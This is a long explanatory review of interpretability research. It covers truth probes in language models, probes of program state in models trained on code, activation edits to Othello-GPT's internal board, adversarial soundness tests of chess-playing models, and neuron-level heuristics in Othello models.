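Probes trained on only one type of sentence often failed on its opposite. With the larger model, the probe trained on plain sentences about cities got most of the negated ones wrong. Probes trained on both types transferred almost perfectly to sentences about a different subject, translation. Wording learned from the sentences about numbers or cities can't explain this success, because it was useless for judging translations.

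Transfer between datasets matters because wording alone could identify true statements in the "larger than" and "smaller than" datasets with 97 to 99% accuracy. A high score within either dataset would therefore be little evidence that the model represents truth.

The probes might also be detecting how likely a sentence is to appear in print, rather than whether it is true. True sentences are often more likely than false ones, but not always. A comment under *How well do truth probes generalise* reports that truth and likelihood are negatively correlated for negated sentences (−0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations), so the true ones tend to be less likely. Truth probes on Llama-2-70B still often worked on these sentences. Marks and Tegmark reported that moving activations along the truth direction could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false, so the direction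 seems to have some effect on the output.

All these statements are short and tidy. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how well probes work on less familiar versions, using ten models with up to 70 billion parameters. They added typos, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them in the style of Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a poor score could not be due to training the probe on a different kind of sentence.

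The researchers measured how unfamiliar a statement was to a model by its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the model's average loss per token. With one 8-billion-parameter model, the probes ranked true statements above false ones at least 96% of the time on the simplest dataset. The probes did worse as perplexity rose, for every model and dataset. The decline was steepest on a dataset of exam questions, and it persisted when the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. Within the Llama 3.1 family, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones, and may have been less so.

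Some of this decline is expected, because a model may be unable to understand a sentence with enough typos, let alone classify it as true or false. Translation and changes in word order are fairer tests, since the meaning is still easy to recover. Together with Garg's results, this suggests that the models have an internal representation of truth that works across subjects when sentences are simple, but is harder to find as the phrasing gets stranger. The largest models in these studies are well behind today's best, so newer ones may be more consistent, but their size alone is no reason to assume they are.

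### Which comes closest to belief

A language model's stored position for Laos lasts from one prompt to the next, as many human beliefs do, and it is mostly accurate. But having a map of a place doesn't require believing that the place exists. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study that found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. A model could represent Middle-earth and the real world in much the same way, and the maps alone wouldn't show which one it took to be real.

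The record that Alice lives in Laos has the same limitation. It is closer to what a reader keeps in mind during a story. The beaker edits show that such records can guide what a model writes, but not whether the model also takes the story to be true.

A mark of truth comes closest to belief, because believing something means taking it to be true. A model that uses such a mark distinguishes what it accepts from what it merely represents. Language models need this distinction more than most systems do, because they process many sentences they should not accept, including fiction, lies and mistakes.

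Belief in general may not require a separate mark of truth. An animal that uses an internal map to find water may believe the water is there without marking anything as true. Philosophers who think beliefs resemble maps could say the same about a language model that relied on its map of the world whenever it gave directions. But researchers would still have to explain why the model uses one map to give directions and another to continue a fantasy novel. Something inside it must make the difference, even if it isn't a single direction that a linear probe can find.

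Researchers usually train truth probes on labels that describe the world, not what the model treats as true. Suppose a model has learned the misconception that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A probe that detects what the model treats as true should classify that claim as true, which would count as an error against the labels. Sentences that the model gets wrong are therefore the best test of whether a truth probe has found something like belief.

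## Decoding program state from models trained on code

A program's state is the set of values its variables hold after a given instruction. Take the three lines "x = 3", "y = x + 4" and "x = y * 2". After the second line, x is 3 and y is 7. After the third, x is 14. Neither 7 nor 14 is in the text, so a model can't copy them and has to work out what the instructions do. Researchers can run the program to get the correct state after every line, which they can't do with a story.

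Bender and Koller doubted that a model could learn from unit tests unless it was equipped to interpret them. Jin and Rinard (2024) tested something very close to this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* by training an ordinary next-token predictor on text in which each program comes after examples of its inputs and outputs.

### A robot on a grid

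The programs are in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and markers. Jin and Rinard used five instructions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. They left out loops and conditions, so each instruction produces exactly one new state.

Each of the 500,000 training texts shows five starting grids, the five grids that a program turns them into, and then the program, which is a random list of 6 to 10 instructions. The grids are written as text, with one token per square. The texts never show the intermediate grids produced as the program runs.

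After training, the transformer was given only the starting and final grids and had to write a program. Its programs were right for all five grids 92.4% of the time. For the first half of training, its output was repetitive, and at one point it wrote the same program for every task, one that picked up a marker nine times. In the next quarter, its programs became much more varied, but the share that were correct rose only from 10% to 25%. Most of the improvement came in the last quarter.

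To look for the intermediate states, Jin and Rinard averaged the model's activations over its layers as it wrote each program. They trained probes to predict from this average which way the robot was facing, how far it was from its starting square, and whether an obstacle was directly in front of it. They scored each probe by the geometric mean of its three accuracies. At the end of the model's training, a linear probe scored 63.2%, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1%, and one with two hidden layers 82.3%.

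Over the second half of training, the probes' scores rose almost in step with the share of correct programs (*R*² was between 0.82 and 0.90). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two things that improve during training tend to correlate.

Every training program had at least six instructions, so the model never saw the result of running just one to five. For those early states, the strongest probe still got the robot's direction right 87 to 89% of the time, about the same as for the sixth, which suggests that the model wasn't just recalling grids it had seen before. The probe's accuracy on position fell from 93% after one instruction to 75% after five. Jin and Rinard take a decline like this as a sign of execution, in which errors build up. But position could equally be easier to predict at first because four of the language's five instructions don't move the robot.

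### States the robot has not reached

The "current" state in these results is the state after the instruction the model is about to write, so it is already slightly in the future. Jin and Rinard also trained probes to read the states one and two instructions later, and the strongest probe scored 79.2% and 77.3%, respectively.

A robot's state often stays the same, so they compared these scores with a rule that takes the true current state and predicts no change. The rule scored 83.9% for the state one instruction ahead and 75.6% for two ahead. Only the strongest probe beat it, and only at two instructions ahead, by 1.7 points. The rule has an advantage because it starts from the true state, while the probe has to read everything from the activations, but the margin is still small.

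The final grids in the prompt may partly explain the probe's accuracy on future states, because they show where the robot has to end up. In another test, Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with blank ones and fed the model the original random program instead of letting it write its own. The strongest probe's score for the state two instructions later fell to 53.9%. Those instructions were random, so nothing could have predicted them, and the drop doesn't show how much the final grids had helped. But the probe scored 82.5% for the state after the last instruction the model had read, so it could follow the robot even when the model hadn't seen the destination.

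### Exchanging left and right

As with Othello-GPT, the probes might have done the work themselves, in this case by running the programs from a record of the instructions. Jin and Rinard's control, which they call a semantic probing intervention, gives the instructions new meanings. Suppose "turn left" now means turn right, and the reverse. A robot that starts facing north, with no obstacles nearby, would pass through these states:

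| Instruction | Real meanings | Left and right exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Facing north | Facing north |
| Turn left | Facing west | Facing east |
| Move | One square west, facing west | One square east, facing east |
| Turn right | One square west, facing north | One square east, facing north |

The researchers then train a new probe to read the states in the last column. The model processes the same text and produces the same activations as before. Only the answers the probe has to learn are different, so despite its name, the method does not intervene on the model.

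If the activations contained only the starting grid and the list "turn left, move, turn right", both probes would have to run the program themselves. One set of meanings is as easy to learn as the other, so the probes should do equally well.

Now suppose the activations contain the robot's real direction. The first probe can simply read "west" after the first instruction, but the second has to convert it to "east". The conversion also depends on how the robot started. If it had started facing west and not turned, the right answer would be "west" under both sets of meanings. Number the directions clockwise from north, from 0 to 3. If the robot started in direction *s* and really faces direction *d*, then with left and right exchanged it faces

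2*s* − *d* (modulo 4).

In the example, *s* is 0 and *d* is 3, which gives −3, or 1 modulo 4, meaning east. The second probe should therefore do worse, but perhaps not by much, because a nonlinear probe could learn this formula.

Jin and Rinard also tried a more drastic reassignment, in which "move" means turn left, "turn right" means move, and the marker instructions turn the robot. These are the scores for the current state:

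| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right exchanged | Drastic reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Swapping the meanings of left and right lowered the probes' scores by 1.7 to 5.9 points. The gap was close to zero early in training and grew as the model's programs improved. This pattern would not appear if the activations only recorded the instructions, so they seem to contain something that fits the real meanings better. But the strongest probe still scored 80.6% on the swapped meanings, which the model had never encountered. The probe must have done a lot of the interpretation or conversion itself, so its 82.3% on the real meanings does not measure how much the model had computed.

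The larger drops in the last column are harder to interpret. Under that reassignment, four of the five instructions turn the robot instead of two, so its direction would be harder to follow even from a perfect record. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, set out what a fair comparison requires. Let *a*(*T*, *P*) be a probe's accuracy when the model trained on meanings *T* and the probe on meanings *P*. With real meanings *M* and substitutes *M*′, the substitutes must be no harder to read, either when the model and probe trained on the same meanings or when they trained on different ones:

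*a*(*M*′, *M*′) ≥ *a*(*M*, *M*) and *a*(*M*, *M*′) ≥ *a*(*M*′, *M*).

The researchers want to know whether training the model on the real meanings helped the probe, that is, whether *a*(*M*, *M*) is greater than *a*(*M*′, *M*). Testing that directly would mean training a second model. But if the second condition holds, showing that *a*(*M*, *M*) is greater than *a*(*M*, *M*′) also shows that *a*(*M*, *M*) is greater than *a*(*M*′, *M*), so training a second probe is enough.

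Jin and Rinard say that the controls in the first version of their study, which used the drastic reassignment, did not meet these conditions. For the follow-up, they rotated the meanings of three instructions, so that two still turn the robot and one still moves it. For states after 6 to 10 instructions, accuracy was about 12 points lower under the new meanings for a probe with one hidden layer and 15 points lower for one with two. For states at depths that the model had never seen as final grids, the drops were about 4 and 7 points. Exchanging only left and right made no difference on average, which Jin and Rinard attribute to the similarity between the two sets of states. That explanation is reasonable, since converting one set to the other is so simple. The effect is modest, but it persists under a fairer test.

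### Variables in larger programs

The robot's whole state fits in a few numbers, whereas an ordinary program can have dozens of variables. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on programs that made 16 assignments, such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", and then asked for the value of one variable. The model answered correctly more than 99.9% of the time, including when it had to follow a chain of four assignments. But when they used linear probes to read every variable's value at the end of each line, the probes on the best layer recovered the complete state only 8.9% of the time. They recovered the values of individual variables that had already been assigned only 30.9% of the time.

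Wu and colleagues swapped in activations from programs with a different starting number and found that the value travels along the chain, from the line that sets b to the line that sets q and then to the line that sets z. They conclude that the model tracks only the variables it needs. This is hard to reconcile with the causal mask, because the model processes these lines before it reaches the request, so its processing of them can't depend on which variable is requested. A better explanation may be that each line holds the value of its own variable, so much of the state is present but no single vector contains all of it.

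The model had also kept a shortcut from early in training of answering with the number on the first line. When that number was the right answer, accuracy fell sharply on programs much shorter or longer than those in training, but when the answer was on a later line, the model performed well on other lengths and on chains of up to 13 assignments.

In models trained on real code, the activations can contain an answer several layers before the model can use it. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models short Python programs whose answer was a single digit. They used a linear probe to test whether each layer's activations contained the answer. They also moved those activations into a run of the model that included the question but not the code, to see whether the remaining layers could produce the answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the remaining layers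 could first do so an average of 10.7 layers after the probe first found the answer, a gap of more than a third of the model's depth.

The models failed in different ways on different kinds of code. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of arithmetic steps from two to four, the share of programs for which Qwen reached a usable answer and kept it fell from 42.6% to 12.6%. It usually failed by reaching the right answer and then losing it in later layers. With function calls nested three deep instead of one, the share fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, usually because the answer never became usable. Qwen is a small model by current standards, so these rates are weak evidence of how the best models perform.

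*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested six models that had to track a variable through synthetic Python programs. When a model gave the wrong answer, a probe still found the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the candidates would. But the probe never did better than a readout of the scores the model gave to the possible answers, so those scores also contained the information.

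On real Python programs, probes in four code models did about as well as picking at random from the values already in the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that the test is limited, because decoding a final value that also appears in the text doesn't show whether the model computed it. The clearest evidence that models track program state therefore still comes from artificial programs.

Developers can avoid the problem by including program states in the training text. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), a Llama model that had only been prompted correctly predicted the full state after a line 10.6% of the time. Models trained on records of running programs predicted which line would run next with 99.5% accuracy, though variables were harder to predict when the models had to skip steps. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes Code World Model, which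 has 32 billion parameters, was trained on records from more than 120 million functions, and can reliably predict execution line by line. However, because such a model has read millions of intermediate states, its accuracy doesn't show whether a model can infer them from instructions.

Sometimes a model can't infer a single program state. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes that real code often depends on random numbers or on replies from other systems, which the model can't see. In those cases, the model can at best keep a probability distribution over possible states.

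### "Meaning" and "intent"

The first version of the robot study, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023), presented its results as support for the view that "meaning is learnable from form". The final version makes a narrower claim about the formal semantics of programs, where a program's meaning is the series of states it goes through for each input. The probes ignored the markers, so they covered only part of that meaning, but the claim is fair under this definition.

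The study counts against Bender and Koller's specific claim about unit tests, because the model had no special mechanism for interpreting examples. However, its training text was unusually convenient, with five examples in the same format before every program, while code on GitHub is much less orderly. The study doesn't refute their broader thesis, which concerns communicative intents, because nobody was trying to communicate anything with a random list of robot instructions, and the grids were just more tokens.

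*Thinking Machines* (2025) objects that a language model's apparent grasp of program state comes from statistical regularities in code and not from "a genuine internal simulation of execution". But a model could learn to simulate execution from those regularities, so the two explanations are not really alternatives. The control with exchanged meanings tests whether a model has learned to do this, and for the robot programs it indicates, with qualifications, that it has. For ordinary Python, the probes have not ruled out the sceptical view.

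"Intent" is harder to defend. Jin and Rinard use the word because the probes could read states that the robot had not yet reached. But the model always wrote its highest-scoring instruction, so the prompt fixed the whole program in advance. A falling ball's position and speed also contain information about where it will land, even though the ball has no intentions. The evidence for intent would be stronger if researchers forced the model to write a wrong instruction and it then steered the robot back to the state that the probe had predicted.

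It is also unclear whether the model uses the states. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard says that the results are consistent with the model using the states to solve the puzzles, but that the experiments were not designed to answer that question. Answering it would require editing the activations.

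## Editing the internal board and watching the predictions change

Researchers have edited activations most thoroughly in Othello-GPT. If the network uses its record of the board to predict moves, changing one square of that record should change its predictions in a way that anyone who knows the rules can work out beforehand.

### One disc

After the opening D6, E6, F6 from the earlier game, White's only disc is on E4, so White can play C4 to trap D4, C6 to trap D5, or E7 to trap E5 and E6.

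If the disc on E6 were white, playing E7 would trap nothing, because the next disc on that line would be White's own. G6 would become legal, because it would trap the black disc on F6. So if researchers change only the network's record of E6, the network should stop predicting E7, start predicting G6, and otherwise make the same predictions.

The method that Li and colleagues used for such edits has five steps:

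1. Run the network on the game as far as a chosen layer, and take the activations *x* at the latest move.
2. Give *x* to the nonlinear probe, and compute the probe's loss against the altered board *B*′. The loss is high at first, because the probe still reads E6 as black.
3. Keep the probe's weights fixed, and use gradient descent to change the activations: *x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*. Here *p*(*x*) is the probe's output, *L* is the loss and α sets the size of each change. Repeat until the probe reads E6 as white.
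4. Put the new activations back, run the next layer and edit again, continuing to the last layer.
5. Compare the network's predictions with the moves that are legal on *B*′.

The fourth step is necessary because later layers also use earlier positions in the game, which the edit doesn't change. In one case, Li and colleagues changed the colour of C4 in a single layer, and the probe read the old colour again at the next layer. The new colour lasted only when they repeated the edit in later layers.

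To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the altered board, took that many of the network's top predictions, and added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missed. A perfect edit would score zero. The altered E6 board has three legal moves. An unedited network whose top three predictions were C4, C6 and E7 would score two errors, one for including E7 and one for missing G6.

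Li and colleagues tried 1,000 edits that led to boards a legal game could reach. Editing reduced the average number of errors in the model's predictions from 2.68 to 0.12. Each wrong move counts as two errors, so 0.12 is about one wrong move in every 17 cases. For another 1,000 edits, which led to boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Both results came from editing five layers, starting with the fourth.

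The altered E6 board is unreachable. Players can fill D6, E6 and F6 only in that order, and the move to F6 always turns E6 black. Since no games lead to an unreachable board, the network has no memorized continuations for it. It must get the legal moves from its record of the squares, whether by a general rule or by many local ones. With a reachable board, the edit might just switch the network from one group of memorized games to another, along with the moves that usually follow.

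Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. They changed each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if the network had learned something about strategy.

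### Adding a direction

After Nanda and colleagues found that the network records discs as "mine" or "yours", they could make the same edits without gradient descent. A linear probe has a direction in the activations for each label on each square. To turn the disc on E6 white when White is to move, they add a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. To remove the disc, they add the "empty" direction instead.

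| Edit | Errors without edit | Gradient descent | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a direction to the activations works at least as well as editing them by gradient descent through a nonlinear probe. It is also stronger evidence, because gradient descent can change the activations in many ways, while adding a direction leaves only its strength to adjust.

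Other edits worked too. After move 30, when there are fewer empty squares and simpler ways to guess legal moves, changing a disc's owner still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues also subtracted the direction for "this disc has just flipped", which should undo a flip. This edit was less precise, reducing the average from 1.69 to 0.49.

They too had to edit several layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier layers wrote before the edit, or that the network may repair its record afterwards, as some language models do. If either is right, an edit to one layer could fail even though the network uses the board.

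Karvonen made similar edits in a chess-playing network, and its moves were then legal on the edited board. So the method also works in a game with several kinds of pieces.

### One board for several sets of rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested whether a network that learns two games keeps a separate board for each. They trained eight-layer transformers on mixtures of ordinary Othello and altered versions. In one, NoMidFlip, a move that traps a long line of discs flips only the two at the ends of the line. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player can move to any empty square next to one of their own discs.

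The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each game, then used the ordinary Othello probe to edit the board while the network was processing one of the other games. These edits worked nearly as well as edits made with that game's own probe. If the network had kept the two boards in unrelated parts of its activations, the ordinary Othello probe's directions should have had little effect on the other game.

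These results support a large overlap between the two records, but they don't establish that the records are identical. For ordinary Othello and DelFlank, matching directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. An edit along one direction therefore also moves the model's internal state about two-thirds as far along the other, and a strong enough edit could make up the difference. Chawla and colleagues had not fully optimised the strength of their edits and acknowledge that it may have been too great.

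A third version, Iago, keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles which token stands for which square. Here matching directions had a similarity of about 0.03. After the best possible rotation of the activations, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. Chawla and colleagues then learned a single rotation from pairs of equivalent games. When they applied it while the network processed an ordinary game, the network predicted the right moves in the scrambled vocabulary. This worked at every layer except the last. Without the rotation, the network's predictions were worse than spreading the probability evenly over the squares.

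Chawla and colleagues could also change which rules the network applied. Some move sequences are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, and so to different legal next moves. They found parts of the fourth and fifth layers that track which game is more likely. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, the unedited network gave 48% of its probability to those legal in ordinary Othello. Editing these parts raised that share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, depending on the direction of the edit. As a control, they edited another attention head in the fifth layer, and the share didn't change.

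A network can contain an editable record of which rules apply, as well as one of the position. The record of the rules selects between two sets that the network has already learned, and it doesn't show how the network represents either set.

### Where edits stop working

Edits don't always work as well as they do in ordinary Othello, even when a probe can read the board perfectly. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same kind of transformer on four versions of the game, changing where players could place discs, stopping discs from flipping, or doing both. All the networks predicted moves almost as well as possible.

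The researchers tried three kinds of edit. The linear edit makes the smallest change to the activations that produces the desired output from a linear probe. The gradient edit follows Li and colleagues' method. The third edit uses an "inverse map", a small network trained to predict activations from a board. The researchers gave it the altered board and used its output to overwrite the activations at one layer.

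In the table, the probe score is the share of a simple baseline's errors that a linear probe avoids. An edit scores −1 if the model's predictions still match the original board and +1 if they match the altered one. This score counts only squares where the edit changes whether a move is legal.

| Rules | Probe | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
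| Place next to own disc, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Place next to own disc, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Ordinary placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The probe was perfect in the game where the edits failed most completely. In that game, each square receives the same colour whatever the order of play. A probe can therefore work out the colours from a network that records only which squares are occupied, but such a network has no separate record of colour for an edit to change. This shows that a probe can decode a variable that the network did not need to represent.

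The third game is harder to explain, because colour does affect which moves are legal. When Brodjian and colleagues trained the inverse map on a single point in the game, its score rose to +0.86. The map also worked at nearby points where the same player was to move, but not on the other player's turns. So the network did respond to a disc's colour, although edits along the directions of probes trained at that single point still failed. A failed edit may therefore be due more to the method than to the network.

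The choice of layer also matters. In ordinary Othello, linear edits and the inverse map worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onward. Brodjian and colleagues argue that the network has assembled the board by the middle layers and then uses it to compute the legal moves, so later edits to the board come too late. Li and colleagues had earlier found that when they edited only the deepest layers, the probe decoded the new board but the predictions still matched the old one.

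Brodjian and colleagues studied a different kind of world, training networks to predict what an observer would see as two discs moved across a flat space. Probes could read the discs' positions, but edits along the probes' directions barely changed the predictions. Edits using an inverse map from positions to activations worked well, but the map seemed to be writing a partly finished picture of the next frame. So the researchers could control the network by specifying positions, although the network may never have represented positions as such.

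All these scores measure only the next prediction. The original moves are still in the network's input, so Brodjian and colleagues had to rewrite the history as well to make an edit last. A person who changed their mind about the disc on E6 would still hold the new belief after later moves.

### Directions that are normally inactive

A successful edit can also create a route to the output that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this as an illusion that can arise when researchers replace only part of an activation with its value from another input.

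Suppose two of the network's activations are *a* and *b*. In ordinary games, *a* is 1 when E6 is black and −1 when it is white, but nothing later in the network uses *a*. The activation *b* is always 0 in ordinary games, but making it negative would change the network's prediction from E7 to G6.

The direction (1, 1)/√2 gives *a* and *b* equal weight. A probe along it computes (*a* + *b*)/√2, which is positive for black and negative for white, so it always gets the colour right. Suppose E6 is black, with (*a*, *b*) = (1, 0), and we replace the value along this direction with the value from a game in which E6 is white. The value changes from 1/√2 to −1/√2, so the edit adds −√2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, −1), giving (0, −1). Because *b* is now negative, the network predicts G6.

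The probe and the edit both worked, but they don't show how the network chooses E7 in a real game. Edits along several directions at once can have the same problem.

The danger is greatest when researchers search for a direction that makes the edit work, because that search favors directions that include *b*. Othello probes are trained only to read the board. Including *b* wouldn't help them, since it never varies in ordinary games, and Nanda and colleagues' training also discouraged unnecessary weights. The illusion is therefore an unlikely explanation for their results, but it isn't ruled out, because their edits change the activations at every layer and could take them outside their normal range.

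To check whether the network is working normally after an edit, researchers could compare the edited activations with those from real games that reach the same board. They can't do this for unreachable boards, because no such games exist. So although unreachable boards are the best for ruling out memorised continuations, they are also the hardest to check.

### When the map is too powerful

A more general objection is to how researchers match a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm. They use an "alignment map" to translate the activations into another set of numbers, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. They replace the numbers for that variable with values from a different input, translate everything back into activations, and let the network finish running. If the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same change, they conclude that the network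 implements the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test means little if the map can be as complicated as anyone likes. Under five assumptions, there is always a map that aligns a network perfectly with any algorithm for the task. The assumptions are that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- the activations in every layer are different for every input;
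- every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network does the task correctly.

Roughly speaking, the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can itself compute what the algorithm would do and then select activations that produce the right output. A powerful probe can similarly compute the board from a list of moves.

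Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. Their language models had to complete texts that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The algorithm identifies the order in which the names appear, then picks the other person. With a powerful nonlinear map, the models matched the algorithm perfectly on texts not used to train the map, even when the models' weights were random. The method also aligned the algorithm with trained models too small to do the task. With a linear map, a larger model came close to matching the algorithm only once it had finished training.

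The proof shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. That limitation is less reassuring than it sounds, because the maps in the experiments did work on new inputs.

Nanda and colleagues' edits are fairly safe from this objection because they use fixed directions that nobody trained to produce the right moves after an edit. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes were more flexible, although they too learned only to read the board. Inverse maps are also nonlinear, and the one for moving discs shows that the problem occurs in practice. But Sutter and colleagues point out that networks may store some information nonlinearly, so a test that allows only linear edits would sometimes miss a record that exists.

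### Chess networks that look almost perfect

All the edits above test networks on typical games. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for cases where a network makes mistakes. They tested for soundness. A network is sound only if it never continues a legal game illegally.

They trained 24 chess models with 12 layers each, using six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained between 500,000 and 10 million games of random legal moves. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the chess engine Stockfish, and 16 million human games from Lichess. One training method was ordinary next-token prediction. Another trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal next tokens. The other two each added a linear probe to one of these methods and trained it together with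 the model, so that the model would also learn to represent the board in a form the probe could read.

On new games, the models made legal moves between 94.65% and 99.98% of the time. All the models trained on the three largest datasets scored at least 99.75%, which most people would take as a sign that they had learned the rules.

Balogh and Jelasity then had an adversary play White against each model. The adversary always made legal moves, and it won if the model replied with an illegal one or wrongly predicted that the game was over. Each test started from one of 1,000 short openings taken from the training games. The table shows how often different adversaries beat two of the models trained only on next-token prediction:

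| How the adversary chose its move | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 67% | 11% |
| The model's own favourite legal move | 17% | 29% |
| The move the model thought least likely | 52% | 7% |
| The move that most misled a probe of the board | 54% | 6% |
| The move after which an illegal reply was most likely | 97% | 39% |

The last adversary beat most of the 24 models nearly every time, and none of the models was sound. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, a little over half of its wins came from the model ending the game too early rather than making an illegal move. Ending early also breaks the rules, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model tracks the pieces.

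The Lichess model's better results depended partly on familiar positions. The strongest adversary's success rate rose from 39% to 67% when games started with 20 random moves, and to 86% with 60. Many models also suddenly began to fail once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum in their training data. The rules of chess don't change at that point, so these models were relying on something besides the position.

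### Do the chess models use the board?

Balogh and Jelasity go further and conclude that the board their probes decode has no causal role in most of the models' predictions.

An adversary that chose moves to mislead the probe made it less accurate, but was poor at making the model play illegal moves. The illegal moves that the model did play were usually also illegal on the board that the probe reported. In the models trained on the largest sets of games, only 2 to 19% of them would have been legal on that board. Training a model together with a probe raised the probe's accuracy to as much as 100%, but barely changed how often the model's moves were legal.

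Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients at the last layer. One is the direction in which to change the activations to improve the probe's prediction of the board, and the other is the direction that improves the next-token prediction. The average cosine distance between the two ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, where 1 means they are perpendicular. They infer that the two tasks use independent parts of the activations.

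These results are good evidence that the models don't choose moves from the board as the probe reads it in the last layer, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the network. The last layer's output goes straight to the part that scores the next token, so no later layer could apply the rules of chess to an altered board. In Othello, edits to the late layers also fail, even though the probe is still accurate there and edits to earlier layers work. A chess model that used the board in its middle layers but not in the last one could produce all of Balogh and Jelasity's results.

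Training with a probe has the same limitation. It rewards a model for having a readable board in the last layer, but the model could represent the board there without using it to choose moves.

A prediction can depend on the board even when its gradient is at right angles to the probe's. Suppose a model stores the states of three squares as three separate numbers, and its next move depends on the second and third. If the probe's output is already certain for those two squares but uncertain for the first, its gradient points along the first number, while the prediction's gradient points along the other two. The gradients are then at right angles, although the move depends entirely on the stored board. Averaging could also hide a connection, because similarities of +0.5 in half the games and −0.5 in the other half would average to zero.

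A better test would be to edit the board in the middle layers of these 24 models and see which moves they predict. Karvonen's successful edits suggest that at least some chess networks would respond, but the networks Karvonen edited were trained differently and used a different notation. Until someone runs that test, Balogh and Jelasity's finding that the models are unsound is much better supported than their conclusion about causation.

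### Which objections remain

For ordinary Othello, edits give good answers to these objections:

- *The network ignores the information that the probe finds.* Changing that information in the middle layers changes the predictions to the moves that the new board allows.
- *The network only recalls how similar games continued.* Its predictions are just as accurate for boards that no game could reach.
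- *Any large change would affect the output.* Random damage would be very unlikely to make one particular move legal, another illegal and leave the rest alone.
- *The edit works through an inactive direction or an overly powerful map.* This is still possible, but unlikely for linear directions that researchers trained only to read the board.

Other objections remain:

- *The network may not apply general rules.* A large collection of local rules could also turn an edited board into the right moves.
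- *The network may not always use the board.* An average over 1,000 typical edits says little about the rare positions that an adversary would look for.
- *The network's own mistakes may have another cause.* These edits all replace a correct record with a false one, whereas the test for misrepresentation requires correcting a false record.
- *The record may be too limited to be a belief.* The edits show that it helps select the next move, but not that the network can use it for anything else.
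- *The record may not be about what is actually true.* An edit would have the same effect on the next move if the network were only working out what would follow from a white disc on E6.

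## How Othello models compute the board

Editing Othello-GPT's record of the board shows that the model uses it, but not how the model computes it from a list of moves. The model might have learned one general procedure for trapping and flipping discs, or it might have learned many special cases. To find out which, researchers have looked at what individual neurons do.

Each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons, which work on one position in the move list at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. If the sum is high enough, the neuron becomes active and adds a fixed vector to the stream. A neuron can therefore work like an if-then rule, and researchers can compare its vector with the probes' directions to see which squares the neuron changes.

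### A rule for one row

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) describes one such rule in the second layer. If B4 and C4 are occupied and someone has just played A4, the rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

This guess is often right, because a disc played on A4 often traps the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. All of them then belong to the player who has just moved, so "yours" is the correct label. But White might play A4 when B4 to E4 are all black and F4 is empty, a move that is legal only because it traps discs on a diagonal. White then traps nothing in that row, but the neuron still marks three of its black discs as White's. When the rule is wrong, later layers correct the error, so the network takes longer to reach the right record.

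The A4 neuron depends on other parts of the model to check its conditions. Attention heads in the first layer detect whether B4 appears earlier in the move list, and if it doesn't, a first-layer neuron suppresses the A4 neuron. The rule also applies only to these squares, so the same pattern one row down would need a different neuron.

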